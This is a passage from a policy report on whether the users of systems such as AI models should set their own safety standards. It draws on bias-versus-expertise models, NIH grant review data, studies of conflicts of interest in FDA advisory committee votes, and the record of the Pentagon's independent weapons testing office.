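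The user stays below the ceiling with probability 1 − 2b, and those cases contribute (1 − 2b)b² to the expected loss. The cases at the ceiling contribute (2/3)b³. The total is b² − (4/3)b³, or 0.054 at b = 0.3. A user with this bias does much better than an uninformed judge, but without the ceiling the user's expected loss would be 0.09, which is worse than that judge's. With the ceiling, giving the user authority is worthwhile up to b = 0.5, where the ceiling is also 0.5 and the user always hits it, so the result is the same as if the uninformed judge had decided.

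| User's bias (b) | Neutral judge who knows nothing | Neutral judge who listens to the user | User with full authority | User with a ceiling at 1 − b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

*Expected loss under each arrangement (lower is better).*

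Whoever sets the ceiling needs to know roughly how biased the user is, but doesn't need to know anything about the particular system. A generalist body that could never run the tests itself is therefore suited to setting the ceiling.

A veto can distort what users propose in a way that a ceiling fixed in advance does not. Dessein found that a decision-maker who delegates a decision but keeps a veto usually does worse than one who gives up the veto, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. A user who expects a veto has reason to propose whatever will get past it, so the proposals carry less information. A fixed ceiling doesn't create this incentive because no proposal can change it.

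The neutral judge could also run tests. Suppose the judge's remaining error after testing is zero on average and has variance v. The judge's expected loss is then v, so the judge does better than a user without a ceiling when v is less than b². This happens when the typical size of the judge's errors (the standard deviation) is smaller than the user's bias.

This requirement is hard to meet when the user's bias is small. At b = 0.1, the tests would have to remove 88% of the variance the judge started with, but at b = 0.2 removing just over half would be enough. A ceiling makes the user harder to beat. At b = 0.3, the tester's typical error would have to be below 0.23 with a ceiling, compared with 0.3 without one.

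### What if nobody knows how biased the user is?

Outsiders seldom know the judge's bias, b. For example, when British police forces asked for their old face-matching threshold back, they revealed the direction of their bias but not its size.

Uncertainty about b weakens the case for giving users full authority. Suppose half of all users have no bias and the other half have a bias of 0.4. The average bias is 0.2, but the average loss is 0.08, twice what it would be if every user had a bias of 0.2. That is about as bad as leaving the decision to someone who knows nothing.

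A ceiling still helps if the outside body underestimates the bias. If it assumes that b is 0.1 and sets the ceiling at 0.9, but b is really 0.3, the loss is about 0.063, compared with 0.054 under the ideal ceiling and 0.09 with no ceiling. Overestimating the bias can do harm. For a user whose bias is only 0.1, a ceiling of 0.7 raises the loss from 0.010 with no ceiling to 0.015, because the user can no longer be permissive when that is the right choice.

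The outside body also has to know whether the NSA is biased toward leniency or strictness. A limit on leniency could help if the NSA is too lenient under NSPM-11, but if it is too strict under the June order, the limit would have to be on strictness.

Squared error also penalizes a standard that is too lenient the same as one that is too strict by the same amount, which seems wrong for many safety decisions. If errors on the lenient side are weighted four times as heavily, the uninformed judge should choose 1/3 instead of 1/2, and the user's break-even bias falls from 0.29 to about 0.19. It makes sense to tolerate less bias when the system is more dangerous.

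Finally, the user may not know the right level exactly. If the user's estimate of it has error variance w, the user loses b² + w on average. A hospital that has never checked its sepsis alert against its own patients might have a small bias but a large w, in which case a neutral tester could quite easily choose a better level.

### Does authority make people learn more?

So far we have assumed that the user already has the relevant knowledge, but in practice acquiring it takes resources. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (Pei, 2015) reworks Crawford and Sobel's model for an expert who has to acquire the information first, as a doctor does when diagnosing a patient. Who gets to decide may then affect how much the user learns. For example, if a regulator will act only on whether the right level is above or below 0.3, a user has little reason to spend resources on a more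 precise answer.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents the best-known theory of this effect. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into finding out which of several projects are good. If the superior finds out, she picks the one she prefers. Otherwise, she approves whatever the subordinate recommends, because she might pick something worse by herself. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

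A subordinate benefits fully from investigating only if his superior doesn't overrule him. If she learns the facts half the time and then does as she likes, he has much less reason to investigate. Giving him formal authority makes him work harder, but she loses control over what he does with the results. Whether she should give it to him depends partly on how similar their aims are.

This strengthens the case for giving authority to users, though probably more for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A hospital learns about false alarms whether or not it controls the threshold, because its nurses have to answer them. But it has to pay someone to check the model's accuracy on its own patients, and it may not bother if a regulator will ignore the result.

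Authority can also affect what users are willing to tell others. Aghion and Tirole show that when two sides' aims differ enough, a subordinate may share less with a superior who has formal authority, for fear of how she will use it. A hospital that expects a regulator to switch off its sepsis alert has a similar reason to keep quiet about faults. When the two sides' aims are close, though, subordination can encourage communication. Taking the decision away from a user who depends on the system may therefore make that user a worse source of evidence.

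Deimen and Szalay (2017) give a reason not to let the expert decide. In their model, the expert chooses what to learn about, and his ideal decision only partly overlaps with the decision-maker's. If he has authority, he finds out what is best for himself and does it. When he has to persuade the decision-maker instead, he knows she will discount self-serving advice, which can lead him to gather information that is equally useful to both of them. In those cases, listening to the expert works better than giving him authority.

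Face matching is an example of how this could work. A police force that controls the match threshold has good reason to count the leads it would lose by raising the threshold. If it had to convince an outside body, it would have more reason to count false matches too. Aghion and Tirole's theory is mainly about how much effort people put into gathering information, and Deimen and Szalay's is about which information they gather. For safety standards, the choice of information may matter more, because harm to affected people is what a user with authority can most easily leave unmeasured.

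Aghion and Tirole's distinction also applies to people who review a user's decisions. An overloaded or rushed superior has less time to inform herself, so real authority shifts to the subordinate. If the two White House officials who review the testing methods under NSPM-11 lack the staff or time to examine those methods, their review may amount to approving whatever the agencies send them.

### Bias and expertise in the same people

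In theory, then, either judge can be better, depending on the size of the bias and the value of the expertise. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, measured both in scientists who reviewed biomedical grant applications for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A reviewer who works in the same area as an applicant can judge the work better, but may also want that area to get more funding.

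Li starts from a yes-or-no version of Crawford and Sobel's model. A reviewer recommends an application to a committee, and gets a private benefit if a project in the reviewer's own area wins. Suppose quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the committee wants to fund only projects above 0.6. A reviewer with a bias of 0.2 would recommend everything above 0.4. A third of the recommended projects would then be too weak, but the committee should still follow the advice, because their average quality is 0.7. At a bias of 0.4 the average falls to 0.6, and with any larger bias the committee should ignore the reviewer.

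Bias and expertise affect funding decisions differently. A biased reviewer raises the chances of every application in their own area, while an expert reviewer raises the chances of good applications and lowers those of bad ones. Li could therefore separate the two if she could measure the applications' quality.

Her data cover 93,558 applications between 1992 and 2005 for the NIH's main research grant, worth $1.7 million on average. About a quarter succeeded. Li could measure the quality of the rejected applications too, because applicants for this grant usually describe research they have nearly finished and tend to publish it with or without the money. She matched each application to the applicant's papers on the same topic from around the time of the review, and counted how often other scientists later cited them. She found no systematic difference in this measure between funded and unfunded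 applications with the same score, which suggests that the grants themselves weren't producing the citations.

Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But reviewers also cite good scientists more often, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with talent. Each committee had about 17 permanent members, who served four-year terms, and 13 temporary ones. The permanent members had more influence, partly because they wrote most of the initial assessments, but the two groups had similar scientific records. To separate closeness from talent, Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Those cited by more permanent members had more influential reviewers close to them, but were not better scientists on average.

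Each additional close permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 21%. Li attributes 0.5 points of this to bias, which helped an applicant about as much as a quarter of a standard deviation more quality would have.

The committees also judged these applications more accurately. An increase in quality large enough to earn 100 more citations raised the chance of funding by 0.67 points for an applicant close to one temporary member and by 1.09 points for an applicant close to one permanent member.

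To find the net effect, Li calculated which applications would have won if committees had treated applicants close to permanent members like everyone else, which removes the effects of both bias and expertise. About 2,500 decisions would have changed, and the funded projects would have produced 2–3% fewer citations. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li writes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

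Committees differed from each other by much more than this. At the median committee, one standard deviation of extra quality raised an application's chance of funding by 6.3%, compared with 4.7% without the influence of close reviewers. At a committee at the 75th percentile, it raised the chance by 13.3%. In the bottom quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to win, perhaps because those committees valued other things, such as helping new researchers. A funder might improve its decisions more by fixing its worst committees than by changing its rules on close reviewers.

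Citations are also an imperfect measure of quality. If a whole field overrates its established scientists, it will fund and cite them too much, and some of the bias will look like good judgement. Li's comparison of permanent and temporary members reduces this problem for individual applicants, but it can't show whether scientists in general value the right research.

The results also don't show that an organisation can safely drop its conflict-of-interest rules. The NIH already barred reviewers from discussing or voting on applications from their co-authors, advisers and colleagues, so Li measured the bias that remained after the most obvious conflicts had been removed. She also couldn't test the effect of having close reviewers explain what they knew and then leave the room before the vote. That might keep most of the expertise and reduce the bias, or the reviewers might slant their explanations,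 as Crawford and Sobel's model would predict.

Bias may also do damage that doesn't appear in the funded projects. In Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013), Li says that researchers who expect a biased review may put less effort into their work and applications. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), she adds that a clubby field may put off minority students or students from rural institutions before they apply. An AI developer that expects a user body to favour its current supplier might similarly decide not to build a safer competitor.

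Li doesn't assume that her result carries over to other fields. She told Kellogg Insight that in financial regulation, for example, the harm from bias may well outweigh the value of expertise. A bad grant mostly wastes money and takes the place of a better project, while a bad safety decision can injure people who had no part in it. The grant reviewers also had much less power than many user bodies. The average applicant had been cited by two of the 30 or so reviewers, and the others could outvote them. Under the June order, the NSA's director must consult other officials, but they can't outvote the director.

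## What do votes on drug advisory committees show?

Li's grant reviewers had little to gain personally from favouring their own field. By contrast, the outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs have sometimes taken fees from drug companies or owned shares in them. These experts vote in public on specific drugs, and the FDA announces many of their financial ties at the start of the meeting, so researchers have been able to compare thousands of votes with the voters' finances.

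### How the committees work

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees, each with its own subject, such as cancer drugs or painkillers. When a company applies to sell a drug, the agency may ask a committee whether the drug is safe and effective enough to approve. Members read briefs and hear presentations from the company and FDA staff, listen to public comments, and then discuss and vote.

Most FDA advisory committees have 11 to 13 members, according to the Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013). Most members are doctors and scientists. One seat usually goes to a consumer representative, who speaks for the general public, and another to a patient representative, who speaks for people with the disease. A drug industry representative may sit with them but has no vote. The FDA can also add specialists as members for a single meeting.

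The votes are only advice. FDA officials make the decision, and they usually agree with the committee. They disagreed in about one in five decisions between 2008 and 2015, according to *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan, 2019). When the two disagree, the FDA is more often the one that favours approval, according to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. Joseph Daval, a lawyer who studied votes from 2010 to 2021, told a conference covered by the medical news site AJMC that the FDA declined to approve 67% of drugs after a negative vote. One exception was aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved over its advisers' objections and the maker later withdrew.

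GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) describes how the FDA screens committee members. Before each meeting, members fill in a form listing their investments, consulting work, grants and similar ties. Federal law bars them from a meeting that could affect their own finances or those of a spouse or child, unless the FDA grants a waiver. The FDA can grant one if its need for the member's expertise outweighs the conflict, or if the interest is too small to matter much. It publishes each waiver with its reasons.

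The agency treats less direct ties, such as a close relationship with someone who has money at stake, as "appearance issues". It can authorise members with these ties to take part, and it doesn't publish the authorisations. In both cases it relies on what members disclose and doesn't check other sources.

GAO counted 496 FDA invitations to 17 meetings of the two committees that review opioids, held between June 2018 and May 2025. Screening for conflicts of interest led to 15 recusals, one waiver and seven appearance authorisations. The waiver went to a member who owned between $25,000 and $50,000 of stock in two competing firms.

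In the Searle institute's data, at least one voting member had a waived conflict at 70% to 90% of meetings in the years before 2008. That share fell to 29% in 2008 and 3% in 2010, after a 2007 law capped the number of waivers. Congress removed the cap in 2012, but the share of meeting participants with waivers stayed below 4% from 2015 to 2024. So most of what researchers know about how conflicted members vote comes from members who served before 2008.

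### Ties to one company and ties to several

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast on 1,168 questions at 379 drug committee meetings between 1997 and 2011. Pham-Kanter used logistic regression to estimate how each kind of financial tie relates to the odds of a favourable vote, while allowing for other factors.

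Members whose only financial ties were to the drug's sponsor, the company seeking approval, were more likely to vote in the sponsor's favor than members with no ties (odds ratio 1.49, p = 0.03). Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had an odds ratio of 1.16, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.48). Members who sat on advisory boards for the sponsor alone had the highest odds ratio, 4.97 (p = 0.005).

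An odds ratio of 4.97 means that these members' odds of voting yes were 4.97 times those of untied members, not that they were five times as likely to vote yes. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. An untied member with a 50% chance of voting yes has odds of 0.5/0.5, or 1. Multiplying by 4.97 gives odds of 4.97, which is a probability of 4.97/5.97, or 83%. If untied members vote yes 90% of the time, their odds are 9. Multiplying by 4.97 gives 44.7, which is a probability of 98%. The same odds ratio therefore means a difference of 33 percentage points on a contested drug but only 8 points on one that nearly everybody likes.

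| Member's ties | Odds ratio | If untied members vote yes 50% of the time | If 70% | If 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 54% | 73% | 91% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% | 78% | 93% |
| Sponsor's advisory board only | 4.97 | 83% | 92% | 98% |

*Probability of a vote for the sponsor, converted from Pham-Kanter's odds ratios.*

Pham-Kanter, who now publishes as Genevieve Kanter, has since described the effect as about 10 percentage points for members tied to the sponsor. AJMC quotes her as saying the figure "went from 50% to 85%" for those who advised the sponsor or held a stake in it. These numbers closely match the conversions from a 50% starting point, so they appear to be the same result restated rather than findings from a second study.

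Votes also varied with the type of financial tie. Milbank Quarterly's press release about the study, *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014), lists owning part of the sponsor and giving paid talks only for the sponsor among the ties associated with more favourable votes. Members who took speaking or similar fees from both the sponsor and its competitors had lower odds of voting for the sponsor than members with no financial ties.

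The evidence that ties to several companies cancel out is weaker than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for members with ties on both sides, calculated from the p-values, runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.8, which includes 1.49, the estimate for members tied only to the sponsor. Although the study found a lean in only one of these groups, it didn't clearly show that the two differ. The interval for advisory board members is wider still, from about 1.6 to 15. They probably did lean towards the sponsor, but the estimate of five is very imprecise.

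Even if the groups do differ, the reason is unclear. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that people with several ties may depend less on any one company, or may simply have more expertise or scepticism. A rule that encouraged advisers to spread their work across companies would reduce bias only if the first explanation is right, and she worried that biased advisers might collect extra ties to hide their bias. Beliefs could also come before the money, since a doctor who already thinks well of a company's drugs is more likely to join its advisory board and would have voted for them anyway.

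### Why other studies found less

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 FDA drug advisory committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one member or voting consultant declared a conflict, but the FDA recused only about 1% of members. The study compared the votes of people with and without financial ties at the same meeting, so those compared were judging the same drug. Members with any tie were 10% more likely to vote for it.

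Oddly, committee members with ties to competitors of a drug's maker were 20% more likely to vote for the drug. Members with ties to the maker itself appeared less likely to support it, but only 11 meetings had enough disagreement to test this, and the result was compatible with a substantial lean in either direction.

If members voted to protect their investments, those tied to competitors should have voted against the drug. Lurie and colleagues suggest that a tie to any company may be a sign of a generally favourable attitude to the industry. A ban on ties might then remove some people with that attitude, but people who share it and have no ties would remain.

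The Searle institute studied 5,719 votes on 416 drugs from 1997 to 2012. Members with waived conflicts of interest voted for approval 64.9% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the rest. When the institute compared members who voted on the same drug, it estimated an odds ratio for approval votes of 1.14 for any conflict (p = 0.39) and 0.91 for ties to the sponsor (p = 0.80). It concluded that conflicts had no measurable effect and that excluding conflicted experts probably does more harm than good.

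That conclusion is too strong. The p-value for sponsor ties implies a confidence interval from about 0.4 to 1.9. The data are more consistent with no effect than with Pham-Kanter's 1.49, but they don't rule out an effect of that size. The institute also grouped all members with sponsor ties together, whether or not they had ties to competitors, which would dilute any tendency to favor the sponsor among members with ties only to it.

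People who study conflicts of interest can have interests of their own. The Searle institute's board of overseers included a lawyer from Pfizer and the general counsel of GlaxoSmithKline, though the institute's reports don't necessarily reflect the board's views. Lurie's study came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA to get more disclosure. Both teams published enough detail for readers to see where their conclusions go beyond their data.

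Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak positive relation between conflicts and approval votes under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict, but a negative relation under a broader definition. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members' votes mixed.

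All this research covers only people who passed the FDA's screening. If the agency keeps out those with the largest stakes, a small effect among the rest may mean that the screening works, but it is weak evidence of how the excluded people would have voted. Some ties are also missing from the public record. GAO cites a 2017 study by Jing Xu and colleagues, which used internal agency information and found 201 appearance authorisations at 385 meetings between 2008 and 2014. A researcher working from public transcripts would count many of the members who received them as having no conflict, which would make members with and without conflicts look more alike than they are.

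### Would the results change without the conflicted members?

Excluding members with conflicts of interest usually doesn't change the outcome of a drug advisory committee's vote. When Lurie and colleagues removed everyone with a declared conflict from the count, the vote became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at 8, but the majority never switched sides. The Searle institute ran the same test on 236 drugs. Removing members with ties to the sponsor changed no recommendations, and removing everyone with a conflict changed five. Two ties became rejections, and the other three changes favoured the drug.

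The exception is a 2005 meeting about three COX-2 inhibitor painkillers. Lurie and colleagues report that members who had taken consulting fees from the makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. The meeting fell outside the dates of Lurie's voting analysis, and it would not have qualified anyway because the FDA classed it as a general meeting rather than one about a specific product.

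Such cases are rare partly because one vote seldom decides the result. Suppose a committee has 11 members, and ten of them are each equally likely to vote yes or no. The eleventh vote decides the result only when the other ten split five to five, which happens about 25% of the time. If a lean towards the sponsor makes the eleventh member 10 percentage points more likely to vote in its favor, the lean changes the recommendation in about 2.5% of votes. A lean of 33 points changes it in about 8%. Members of real committees agree with each other more than this, so one person's vote probably matters even less.

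So these tests mainly show that a committee can have a biased member without the bias changing its decision. They don't show that the bias is harmless in a body with fewer votes. When one person decides, as the NSA's director does under the June order, any bias directly affects the decision.

Removing votes after the fact also doesn't remove the influence of what the voters said. A respected specialist can persuade several colleagues before anyone votes, and the FDA considers members' contributions to the discussion more important than their votes. The Searle institute acknowledges this problem and also describes a study by the political scientist Susan Moffitt of what happened to drugs after approval. Drugs that had gone to a committee were less likely to need serious safety warnings later, but within that group, problems were more common when conflicted members had taken part. This could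 be an effect of bias, or it could be that new and risky kinds of drugs need the specialists who are most likely to have worked for the industry.

### The cost of leaving experts out

Lurie and colleagues mention a committee that considered whether muraglitazar, a diabetes drug, harmed the heart. No cardiologist took part, partly because the committee's only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. Such a committee is independent but lacks the expertise most relevant to its decision.

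The FDA commissioned research on how often it faces this choice. According to the Searle institute, it found that members with more expertise were more likely to have needed waivers, and that many of their possible replacements would also have needed waivers or might not have been available. In 2011, the head of the agency's drug centre said the new limits had made it hard to fill vacancies with experts in highly technical fields. The paperwork may also put people off. FAS's *Leveraging AdComm Membership* reports that the conflict rules deterred some members from returning.

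Members disagree about how much this matters. In a 2024 survey by 3D Communications, *FDA's Use of Advisory Committees*, one former temporary member recalled being one of the few voters with clinical expertise in the subject. Another wanted only one or two specialists at each meeting, with no ties to the sponsor. A third thought non-specialists should keep their votes because they had no "skin in the game".

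Cooper and Golec found that after the 2007 law in effect excluded members with conflicts, members' average expertise fell sharply and the committees voted for approval more often. Supporters of the law would have expected fewer votes for approval. Perhaps less expert members find it harder to see the weaknesses in a company's case. But the same law told the FDA to send every drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or explain why it hadn't, so the committees may have started seeing more drugs that were easy to approve. It is hard to separate that effect from a loss of expertise by comparing votes before and after the law.

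The less expert committees did not necessarily give worse advice. Judging that requires knowing which drugs deserved approval. In *FDA Advisory Committees*, Golec and Cooper (2015) used the FDA's final decision as one benchmark. When the FDA approved a drug, members with conflicts of interest were around 40% less likely than others to have disagreed. This is hard to interpret because the FDA decides after hearing the committee, and because conflicted members and FDA staff could share the same mistakes. The other benchmark was the stock market's reaction to the committee's recommendation. A recommendation that doesn't surprise investors may be a good one, but it may also just be what they expected of that committee.

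There is some evidence that the agency could find more independent experts by looking harder. GAO suggested in 2008 that better recruitment would find qualified people without conflicts. Lurie and colleagues found that the share of members and consultants with conflicts was at or below 20% on 7 of 16 committees, but 51% on the committee for anaesthetic drugs. Some fields probably have fewer independent specialists than others, so under a single limit for all committees, some would lose much more expertise than others. The testing of frontier AI models is a young field and could be one of those with fewer independent specialists.

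### Who decides whether to ask?

Rules about who may vote on a drug matter only if the FDA sends it to a committee. Daval found that the FDA sent about half of new drugs to one in 2010 and 6% in 2021. The number of meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 8 in 2021. The FDA still followed the committees' advice in most cases.

The FDA changed its approach again in April 2025, when its commissioner announced that it would remove industry representatives from committees wherever the law allowed, to reduce the appearance of industry influence. Federal law requires an industry seat on some committees, including those for new drugs. Industry representatives on the drug committees don't vote, so removing them where the law allows will mainly affect the discussion.

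The FDA also held five meetings of what it calls expert panels in 2025. Scientists on these panels review evidence and can recommend regulatory action, much as a committee would. FDA officials told GAO that the panels don't fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law that governs the independence and openness of advisory committees. This lets officials get outside advice without following the committee rules.

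Even for the committees, outsiders can't see how the FDA decides what counts as a financial conflict. The agency withdrew its guidance on this in 2019, intending to update it, and still hadn't published a replacement when GAO reported in March 2026. A law had required new guidance more than 13 years earlier. The health department agreed to GAO's recommendation to set a timetable.

Officials can also cite conflicts of interest as a reason to replace a whole panel. In June 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. He had argued that most of them had received substantial funding from drug companies. PharmaVoice cites a later analysis that found the committee's rate of conflicts had fallen from nearly 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. An official who chooses a panel's members can influence the result more than a member with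 a consulting fee can, and no study of individual votes would detect that influence.

Some people in the field would stop the voting because they think votes constrain the agency and the discussion is the useful part. Lurie, who later worked at the FDA, disagreed in testimony published by the consumer group CSPI (2024). One practical argument for his view is that without recorded votes, neither he nor Pham-Kanter could have looked for bias.

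### Patients, doctors and the general public

Nearly all the conflicts in these studies are ties to drug companies. A police force or spy agency may have no financial tie to its software's maker, but it wants the software because it needs it for its work. The nearest equivalent in drug approval is a patient who needs a treatment, or a doctor who has nothing else to prescribe.

Patient and consumer representatives both vote differently from experts. When the Searle institute compared members voting on the same drug, patient representatives had 2.24 times an expert's odds of voting for approval, and consumer representatives had 0.57 times those odds. If experts split evenly on a drug, about 69% of patient representatives and about 36% of consumer representatives would vote yes. Both differences were statistically significant, and both were larger than the institute's estimate for a financial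 conflict, which would raise an expert's chance of voting yes from 50% to 53%.

This is some of the best evidence in this report that people who need a product, or speak for those who do, tend to judge it more leniently. But it doesn't show that the patients are wrong. A person with a fatal disease can reasonably accept a risk that a healthy person would refuse, and patients usually bear the drug's side effects themselves. They are more like a pilot using an autopilot than a police force whose false matches harm other people. There is less reason to respect a user body's own tolerance for risk when its errors harm others.

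Money may also explain part of the difference. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) covers 234 meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at about 11%, the group had received money from the sponsor of the drug under review. The public often had no way of knowing. The FDA's disclosure form covers such ties under "Other Involvements" but doesn't require members to list them individually.

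Kanter and Mankowitz didn't test whether these ties affected votes. The Searle institute found that patient representatives with a waived financial conflict voted for approval 86% of the time, and those without one 68%. But the first group cast only about 2% of the 663 conflicted votes, or roughly 13, so a couple of different votes would have changed the 86% considerably. The 68% is more informative, and it was still higher than the 63% for experts without conflicts, although some of these patient representatives may have belonged to industry-funded groups without anyone recording it.

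Members of the public who speak at the meetings lean further towards approval. Mass General Brigham's *Positive experiences conflicts of interest dominate FDA drug advisory meetings* describes an analysis of 1,481 testimonies from 2015 to 2023. Most speakers supported approval, especially patients who had used the drug, their families, and people who reported conflicts of interest. Nearly half reported a conflict, according to Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). In the studies that Gentilini and colleagues reviewed, speakers with financial ties had 3 to 6.1 times the odds of testifying favourably.

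These speakers know things the committee may not, such as what it's like to live with the disease or take the drug every day. But they aren't a random sample of users. Lurie and colleagues counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to the meeting, and companies have little reason to fly in someone whose condition got worse. Patients who stopped taking the drug are also less likely to come on their own. A committee that treated the testimony as a survey would overestimate how well the drug works, even if every speaker told the truth. An AI standards body that asked only current users about a system would have a similar problem, because it would miss organisations that had tried the system and dropped it.

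Much less is known about doctors. HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval* reports that clinicians gave 21% of the public testimonies. The main studies of voting members group them by their financial ties or by the seat they hold, not by whether they treat patients with the disease. Some respondents to the 2024 survey said that too many members no longer see patients, and wanted more practising clinicians on the committees. It would be useful to know whether these clinicians vote like patients or like the other experts, because most user bodies are closer to the position of a doctor who prescribes a drug to other people than to that of a patient.

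The committees give a separate vote to someone who represents the general public, and that person leans in the opposite direction from the patient representative. The June order on AI models gives no comparable seat to the people a model could harm.

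## What does independent weapons testing add, and what does it cost?

The US armed services have a large part in judging the weapons they will use, because they test those weapons themselves. Since 1983, a separate Pentagon office has checked those tests and given Congress its own verdict on major weapons. Four decades of records show what this outside check added and how it can fail.

### Who does which job

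Contractors and government engineers do developmental testing to check whether a design meets its technical specification. Operational testing comes later, when ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage. In live-fire testing, testers fire real munitions at a vehicle or ship to see whether its crew would survive, or at realistic targets to see whether the weapon destroys them.

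The service that wants a weapon writes the requirements for it, and a joint military council approves them. The service then runs the operational tests through its own test agency. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) describes these agencies as representing the customers, such as the combat units that will receive the weapon.

The Pentagon test office (formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, or DOT&E) is not part of any military service. Every programme on its oversight list, which by law includes all the major ones, needs the office's approval for its test plans. The office's staff monitor the tests and analyse the data. Before a weapon goes into full production, the director tells the defence secretary and Congress whether the testing was adequate, whether the weapon is effective in combat, and whether it is "suitable", meaning reliable, safe and practical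 enough to use in the field.

Senior Pentagon officials, not the director, decide whether to start full production, and they can go ahead after a bad report. In the 1990s the services argued that once full production had begun, the director's office had no power to insist on further tests or to approve the plans for them.

### Why Congress wanted a second opinion

According to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), Congress created the office after reports that conflicts of interest had led to inadequate tests and new weapons that performed poorly. The usual examples are the M16 rifle, which jammed in combat in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, an Army anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests. In *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, POGO, a watchdog group that campaigns for the office, quotes a Marine who said that as many as half the M16s failed in some fights. The Senate voted 91 to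 5 to create the office.

Some accounts also cite the Army's Bradley Fighting Vehicle, an armoured troop carrier, though that case led most clearly to a 1986 law on live-fire testing. James Burton, an Air Force colonel, spent years trying to get the Army to fire real anti-tank weapons at a Bradley loaded with fuel and ammunition, as it would be in combat. The test results were bad enough to make the Army redesign the vehicle's armour and fire protection, according to POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon Testing Benefits* (2015).

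The Army had good reason to want the test, because its own soldiers would have burned in those vehicles. But the officials who manage the Bradley's development aren't the soldiers who ride in it. GAO found that programme managers work mainly towards targets for cost, schedule and performance, and that postponing a difficult test can spare a programme unwelcome attention. An organisation that uses a system can include both the people who would suffer if it were bad and the people whose careers depend on its approval, and the second group usually has more say over the tests.

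### Where the office and the services disagreed

In 1997 GAO looked closely at 13 weapons. For five of them, the test office's conclusions differed from the service's.

One was the M1A2 tank, which Army testers considered suitable for combat after tests in 1993. The office called it unreliable and unsafe. The turret moved without a command, hot surfaces burned people who touched them, and the heavy machine gun sometimes fired by accident. The Army said it didn't need to test the tank again, but the defence secretary's letter to Congress required it to. In the 1995 tests the turret again moved by itself, and the Army had to stop and make more design changes. When testing resumed in July 1996, the safety problems were gone.

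The office also disagreed with the Army about the Javelin, an anti-tank missile that a soldier carries and fires. It rejected some of the Army's reliability data as unrealistic and concluded that the launch unit broke down too often. The Army then changed the design. By that point it had made more than 50 changes to the weapon since its main operational test, and it planned to start full production before testing it with troops again. The office insisted on a test first, and required soldiers to carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Infantrymen would have known that missiles get knocked about on a march, but it took an outside office to get this into the test. Some of the missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed pin and wiring harness.

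The Air Force judged Joint STARS, a radar aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground, "suitable with deficiencies", but the office's verdict was "as tested is unsuitable". The aircraft had met 18 of 71 performance criteria, and the other 53 needed more testing. The Air Force also wanted to write "nothing significant to report" for times when hills blocked the radar and the crew could see nothing, and the office disagreed.

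In a later dispute, a service tried to change the standard instead of the weapon. In 2011 the office noticed that the specifications for the Army's new Paladin howitzer, a large gun on tracks, would not protect its crew against threats the Army itself had listed in its requirements. The Army responded by rewriting the requirements so that the howitzer would travel only on routes already cleared of most roadside bombs. The office objected that this looked unrealistic given recent combat experience. The Pentagon's acquisition chief then ordered the Army to develop armour for the underside, at an estimated $1.6 million for the first five kits. British police chiefs similarly lowered their face-matching threshold, but no outside body could object before the change took effect.

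The office had power over tests but not over production. The Pentagon approved full production of the M1A2 and Joint STARS even though the office had reported faults in them. It also approved full production of the C-17 transport aircraft, after tests that the office had forced the Air Force to run showed that turbulence behind one C-17 could collapse the parachutes of troops jumping from others in close formation. But Congress and the defence secretary had at least read about these faults before they paid for more aircraft and tanks.

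### How much of this is due to independence?

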